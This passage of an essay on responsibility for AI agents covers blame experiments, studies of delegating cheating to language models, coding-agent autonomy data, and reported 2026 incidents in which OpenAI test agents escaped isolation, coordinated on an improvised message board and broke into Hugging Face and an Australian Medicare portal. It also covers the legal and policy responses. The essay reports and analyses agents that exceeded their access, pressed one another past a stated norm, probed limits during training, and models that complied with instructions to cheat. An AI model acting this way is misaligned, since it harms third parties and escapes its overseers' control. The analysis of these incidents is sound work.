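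The fifth study left out the developer and described the system as two parts: a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. These are the average blame ratings:

| Story | Brown | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in story |
| Same, with a developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Same, with the system in two parts | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | Not in story |
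| Brown asks only for money | 50 | 74 | Not in story |
| Same, with a developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Same, with the system in two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not in story |

Adding the developer did not significantly change how much blame the system received in either version. It lowered Brown's blame by 13 points when he had asked only for money, even though this story portrayed him as more careless. That reduction was barely statistically significant, and it again depends on comparing separate samples.

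Participants may have reasoned that a badly tested system would eventually have done the same for another user. They rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without Brown at 57 when the story included the developer and 41 when it did not. In the stories where Brown ordered the hacking, including the developer raised this rating even more, from 24 to 59, but did not reduce his blame. The belief that someone else could have set off the same harm probably reduces blame only for a user who meant no harm.

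Brown's 36 is also surprisingly low for someone who had left the system unsupervised. By contrast, Beckers's participants held Robyn far more responsible than the car for failing to take over. Drivers are familiar with the duty to watch the road, but only the developer claimed that Brown had a duty to watch the AI system. This fits the idea that people mainly blame whoever failed to do a job that was accepted as theirs.

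Dividing the system into a model and a tool lowered Brown's blame to 28, but each part got about as much blame as the whole system had. Participants rated every party separately, so an extra party could increase the total. They blamed the tool slightly more than the model. If jurors did the same, a company whose software carried out the harmful step might get more blame than the company whose model planned it. However, the story did not say who had made either part.

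The paper also reports that the division made the AI system seem less of a cause, with a rating of 69 instead of 80. However, 69 is the rating for the language model alone. The paper says it used the average for the two parts, which is about 74.

### Whether the results show a responsibility gap

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap. Participants blamed the AI system heavily but still gave the developer a blame rating of 82. If a court disregarded the system and divided damages in proportion to the ratings for the developer and Brown, the developer would pay 69% and Brown 31% in the case where Brown had asked only for money.

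This shows that people don't necessarily excuse a careless developer when the machine is autonomous. But Matthias's argument is about developers who could not have predicted what their machine would do, and each developer in these stories had either ignored a danger or skipped tests that could have revealed it. A better experiment would add a developer who had tested the system thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

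The story in which the system chose both the goal and the means is closer to Matthias's case, because Brown had very little control. Participants still gave him a blame rating of 49, which looks more like a moral crumple zone than a responsibility gap. But they had no developer to blame, and their ratings can't show whether blaming Brown was fair.

It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond one spectacular crime. People might judge an agent that accidentally deletes a client's files quite differently. Each version had only 50 to 82 participants, all from Britain or the United States, and nobody gained or lost anything from their ratings.

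### Asking a machine to cheat

It is unclear from Brown's story whether he would have objected to the hacking. Some users may prefer not to know how an agent gets results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine.

In one study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

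- *Rules.* They specified which number to report for each possible roll.
- *Examples.* They chose a set of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six.
- *A goal.* They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 75% of those who delegated by giving rules, 50% of those who gave examples and 15% of those who set a goal. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar.

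Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the program worked out the rest, without having to spell out the lie as she would in a rule to report every roll of one as a six. The researchers cite the real case of a rent-setting algorithm, marketed as a way to raise prices at every opportunity, that engaged in illegal price fixing.

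The explanation does not account for why people who wrote rules, and so had to spell out their lies, still cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps a false report feels less like one's own when a program submits it.

The scoring also made honesty look rarer with the dial. Only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been scored as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect.

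### Written instructions and refusals

People usually give AI agents written instructions, which can range from explicit rules to vague goals. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for the die task and reported that about 25% of those instructions asked for some cheating. They were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%.

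Language models followed instructions to cheat as much as possible far more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to reduce cheating by the newer models in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

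People often refuse to cheat for someone else, so an order is a poor excuse for cheating. This helps explain why Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown so heavily when he hacked on the machine's orders.

Vague instructions make it easier for users to ask for cheating without feeling dishonest, and they may reduce the blame if somebody finds out. Participants blamed Brown 37 points less when he asked only for money than when he ordered the hacking, but they had no reason to think he expected a crime. They would probably blame a user more if they knew he had been vague on purpose, because in Alicke's culpable control model people consider whether someone wanted the outcome and foresaw it. An experiment could test this by asking people to judge someone who turned the dial to profit and knew what the program would do.

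Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Contributing in that game can also benefit the contributor, whereas reporting a die roll honestly only costs money.

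Many people would also rather not delegate such tasks. After trying both the die task and delegation, 74% of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, as did 74% in the tax task. Even most of those who had cheated preferred to do it themselves. But both tasks were short and easy, so people may feel differently about work that takes hours.

### How much freedom programmers give their agents

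Programmers already delegate hours of work to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let it act entirely without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

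Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) They didn't necessarily trust it less, because a user who has turned off approvals can't stop a mistake by rejecting an action and has to interrupt instead. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and intervene only when something looks wrong.

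The figures do not prove that experience creates trust, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. Anthropic also notes in its post that some users may simply have changed the default to suit their preferences once they knew the product.

The longest periods of independent work have also grown. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models are not the only cause. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic concludes that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". However,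 Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and an agent that can finish a long task may still do damage along the way.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, closer to Anthropic's figure for new users. Much more often, after about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then corrected it. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code, so even users who left all the coding to the agent were not entirely passive.

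Correcting the agent afterwards works for a badly written function but not for a deleted database, and it depends on the user noticing the problem. Code from sessions where the agent wrote everything had 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. Some of this difference may come from the users, since people who hand over all the coding may be less experienced or care less about security in that project.

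### Whether approving each action is real control

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

An experiment Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This resembles the automation complacency that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash.

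The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly approvals work. But many users had already stopped using approvals, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

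Users were much stricter about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed before starting work. Users can see from a plan what they are going to get, while a single command may mean little to them. They may also have rejected many plans because they wanted something else rather than because the plans were dangerous. Still, reviewing the plan appears to give users more influence over the agent than approving its individual commands.

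*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about giving coding agents more autonomy. About 66% of the responses mentioned reliable work, and 59% included a request for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo what it had done. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action".

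Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. Approving code this way gives the developer little control but leaves a record of the approval. If the code later causes harm, that record could make the developer look more responsible than they were.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy and that its abilities don't dictate it. Setting a default is one such choice, and it could affect blame because someone who leaves the default unchanged may never have thought about the risk that a person who turns off approvals has chosen to take. But users can still switch back to approving each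 action, and Arnestad's participants blamed a car's owner more when the car had a manual mode. Changing the default may therefore shift less blame to the company than expected.

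## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and who was held responsible

In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without the knowledge of the companies that had built the agents. Two of these intrusions, both by OpenAI's agents, are especially well documented. In June an agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

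### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software, and relied on isolating them from the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck found ways around the isolation, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers.

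From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted more than 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack itself, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's test would have accepted, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it.

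The Medicare agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI took much longer to discover and report the Medicare intrusion:

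| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from intrusion to discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Time from discovery to notice | About a day | At least 29 days |

Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The Australian government, by contrast, did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI eventually made that report voluntarily, whereas Cruise had left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its account to regulators.

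OpenAI sent the report to an email address for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's staff used AI to write parts of the email. The intrusion did not come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

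McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that models from Anthropic and other developers also hacked companies. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), another law firm's analysis, mentions an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI agents. OpenAI says it is investigating, and it has notified dozens of outside organisations about what its agents did.

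### Whom people blamed

Most of the criticism concerned OpenAI, and much of the evidence came from the company's own technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

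OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. This may excuse those leaders but not the company, because somebody there had seen the problem and the people deciding whether to continue did not hear about it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

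METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May, which matter most in judging whether OpenAI was careless. The investigation is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI should have known.

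Some people close to the case were lenient towards the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same article goes further, claiming that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI later published, contradicts this. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. A third then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

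These agents could state the norm, and at least one briefly acted on it, so they partly met the path model's conditions for blame. But the lawmakers and plaintiffs who wanted someone held responsible all pursued companies and executives. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, which is more like containing a hazard than punishing a wrongdoer.

The victims' weak security also contributed to the intrusions. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's platform and used its customers' login credentials that they had found exposed on the internet. A homeowner who leaves a window open deserves much less blame than the burglar, but an organisation that holds other people's data has a duty to protect it. Carol Tomé, the chief executive of the delivery company UPS, accepted this duty at a conference in December, saying she would feel "very responsible" if something happened to her company's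 data, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026).

At the same conference, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, compared the question of whether AI companies should be liable to whether computer makers should pay when someone uses their devices to cause harm. The comparison fits a case where a criminal tells an AI system to attack a bank, but not the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had told the agents to attack it and the company that made them was also running them.

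### Did the agents "go rogue"?

The Australian prime minister's office blamed the Medicare intrusion on "a rogue AI agent" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

The phrase is accurate in that nobody told the agents to break into anything, but it is misleading if it suggests that they had abandoned their work or turned against their makers. The Medicare agent was looking for data on medical spending, as instructed. Most of the published evidence on the Hugging Face agents shows them trying to pass OpenAI's test. The phrase best fits a few agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information for the group.

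Calling the agents "rogue" also leaves out how they came to behave this way. OpenAI found that during training its models had increasingly cheated by looking for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the later attack more likely. If a developer's training rewards an agent for breaking limits, the developer can hardly call the agent rogue when it does so again.

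Even so, there is little sign that the phrase takes blame away from the company. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants AI companies to be liable for such attacks, and the Australian government used the word while planning penalties for them. OpenAI (2026) gave its first announcement a milder title, writing that it and Hugging Face were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", without mentioning a rogue agent or an attack. Willison's "accidental attack" is a better description, because it makes clear that there was an attack and that no person intended it.

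Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer heavily even when they also blamed the AI system, so calling an agent "rogue" may add to the blame it receives without reducing the developer's. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same account of the attack with and without the word "rogue", then asking how much the company should pay.

### The problem of intent

The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at the Senate hearing, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*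 (2026).

In August, the federal appeals court for the western United States ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Perplexity's agent shops for customers who ask it to, so somebody chose to send it to Amazon, but nobody chose to send OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. If only a person can access a computer, and no person meant to, the hacking law may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though a human who did the same things would probably have committed a crime.

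Treating the agent as a tool doesn't establish the missing intent. Under a leading statement of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by claiming that its software acted independently, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. But a roofer who accidentally drops his hammer on a passer-by isn't guilty of assault just because the tool was his, though he may have been careless.

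Negligence law covers careless conduct that causes foreseeable harm. The case against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face looks fairly strong, because the company was testing its agents' ability to hack, had reduced their safeguards, and had already seen forbidden internet access. The events of late May look very much like a dog's first snap, which puts its owner on notice that it may bite. OpenAI could answer that it didn't foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but negligence law doesn't usually require a defendant to predict the exact victim.

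The case against OpenAI over the Medicare portal is weaker, because the company had less reason to expect an agent to break into a government website while researching medical spending, and the harm was slight. But that agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company had connected it to the outside world.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI, neither brought by Hugging Face or the Australian government, will test some of these arguments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. That response may persuade a court that no further order is necessary, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful before the attack.

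Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman personally. The attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. The suit relies on consumer protection law, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hack a computer.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

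On 1 October Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would change the hacking law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* has a misleading title, because the bill would make people and companies liable, not agents:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
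- *Developers* would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

The rule for developers avoids the problem of intent because it depends on what they knew about the agent's abilities. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so, and the dispute would have been over whether its precautions were reasonable. A prosecutor could point to the reduced safeguards and the missed signs. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure a model's abilities with every safeguard on, and that it had tried to isolate the agents. As more models become able to hack, almost every developer will have reason to know that its own can, and most cases will depend on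 the precautions.

The rule for operators is less clear, because "recklessly" could describe the agent's behaviour or the operator's. Hawley seems to mean the operator's, since he wrote in an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Someone who gives an agent a bank login and ignores repeated warnings would probably count as reckless, but someone like Henry Brown, who asked a widely available system for money and had no reason to expect a crime, probably would not.

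Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but his bill is closer to a negligence standard. The bill would not hold a developer liable if it had taken reasonable precautions, and the victim might have to bear the loss. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which fits Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", better than Hawley's bill does. Developers would then have to pay even if they had been careful, as the keepers of the panicking horses had to in England.

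Hawley also argued that agents are products and that companies have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone. This argument works for an agent that a business has bought, but it is harder to apply to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. A better comparison might be a chemical plant whose experiment poisons the neighbours, because the neighbours would have a legal claim whether or not the plant sells anything.

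The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. It faces opposition, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China. In the House, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order could limit an attack in progress but wouldn't decide who pays for the damage.

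### Contracts that make the customer responsible

While Congress considers making developers liable, at least one large developer is trying to pass responsibility to its customers. Dickinson Wright reports that the developer's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term matters when another company operates the agent, so it couldn't have affected the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI was both developer and operator.

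If a furniture shop hires an agent to track competitors' prices and the agent breaks into a rival's ordering system, the rival can still try to sue both the shop and the developer, because it never signed the contract between them. That contract affects whether the shop can recover its losses from the developer afterwards. It also wouldn't protect the developer from prosecution, because a private contract can't make a company immune from criminal law.

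Some terms of this kind are defensible, because the shop decides which passwords the agent gets. But Barabander's cheapest cost avoider test would divide the loss according to the fault, as with the copied model, and the words "solely responsible" rule that out.

Within the customer's company, the blame may fall on the person in charge of security. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes Trellix's survey of 600 chief information security officers. It found that 69% worried about their own liability, and 92% said their accountability for incidents involving insiders, including employees and often AI agents, had grown that year. Trellix is a security company, so it benefits if security officers are worried. Still, the officers could end up in a moral crumple zone, because an agent can use an employee's login to do things that no individual approved,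 and 63% of the officers said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI.

### How Australia responded

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. But the Australian Federal Police said they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a court would have found an offence.

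On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that AI companies will have to report breaches and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Under such a law, a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that anyone meant to break into a computer.

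Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun suits a company that removes an agent's safeguards and connects it to the internet. It is less fair to a company that tested its agent carefully and found nothing wrong, the case that worried Matthias. How fairly the offence treats such companies will depend largely on whether it includes a defence for taking reasonable care.

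Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because OpenAI discovered the intrusion by reviewing billions of its own test and training runs, and other companies would have a reason not to look if reporting led straight to a heavy fine. But the protection would need a firm deadline, or a company could wait a month, as OpenAI did, and still claim credit for honesty.

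The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny. The public therefore can't see how the review divided responsibility between OpenAI and the agencies whose website was vulnerable. Emails and text messages released to parliament in November do show that the government caused some of the delay.

### What the public thinks

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended ten days earlier, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

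It is harder to show that the intrusions caused this distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before any of the intrusions became public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents, a change that small could be due to chance. September's news also included an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the risk of human extinction, so even a larger change couldn't have been clearly attributed to the intrusions.

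A British survey asked who should be responsible if someone's personal AI agent breaks the law. According to TechRadar's *'You could be responsible for what your AI does'*, 40% named the company that built it, 25% the service it was accessing and 18% the user. The 40% is a plurality, though TechRadar calls it a majority. The developer ranks above the user, as in Carro and Lagnado's ratings when Brown had asked only for money. The 25% is more surprising, because the service could be the victim. Perhaps respondents imagined a shop or bank that should have refused the agent's request. The survey came from a public relations agency for cybersecurity companies, so its results need confirming.

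Americans also worry more about people than about agents. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing harm. The question was about future danger, not blame, but the answers suggest that a summer of news about rogue agents had not convinced most people that agents were the main threat.

There is less evidence about whether people stopped using agents. In the Trellix survey, 95% of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous year, so such systems are evidently widespread, but this doesn't show whether companies restricted them after July. In the British survey, 34% wouldn't be comfortable giving an agent any control over their lives, and only one in ten would give it total control. These answers describe people's trust in agents, and their behaviour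 may differ. A better test would compare the permissions that the same companies gave their agents before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

Most people don't seem to want to give up AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow its development, not stop it. Someone can distrust OpenAI's executives and still use ChatGPT at work.

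### What the companies offered

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed some training of its most advanced models, restricted their internet access and increased its monitoring of their reasoning. It also commissioned the outside investigation and published its own report, in which it called the attack a "warning shot". Publishing so much made it easier for critics to show what the company had missed. But IANS's specialists said the report left open broader questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

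The promised monitoring also has a weakness. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that agents are often too fast and numerous for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted the law to require companies to let outside evaluators work inside them during development. That would address the problem with the METR and Redwood investigation, in which OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined.

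In late September the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House commitment to internal controls and audits, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the Senate hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and was working with Congress on safety legislation.

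Altman was also absent from an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, as Pearlman (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised instead. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, a Polish article based on BBC reporting, says he offered that OpenAI would monitor tests in real time, set up a local team, and notify victims even before it fully understood what had happened. He also supported a law that would make such reports compulsory.

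Kwon said that OpenAI had notified the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, and offered this as evidence that the changes were working. Notice of the Medicare portal intrusion had taken at least 29 days. But OpenAI was still reporting a new intrusion, and prompt notice lets a victim limit the damage without making the next intrusion less likely.
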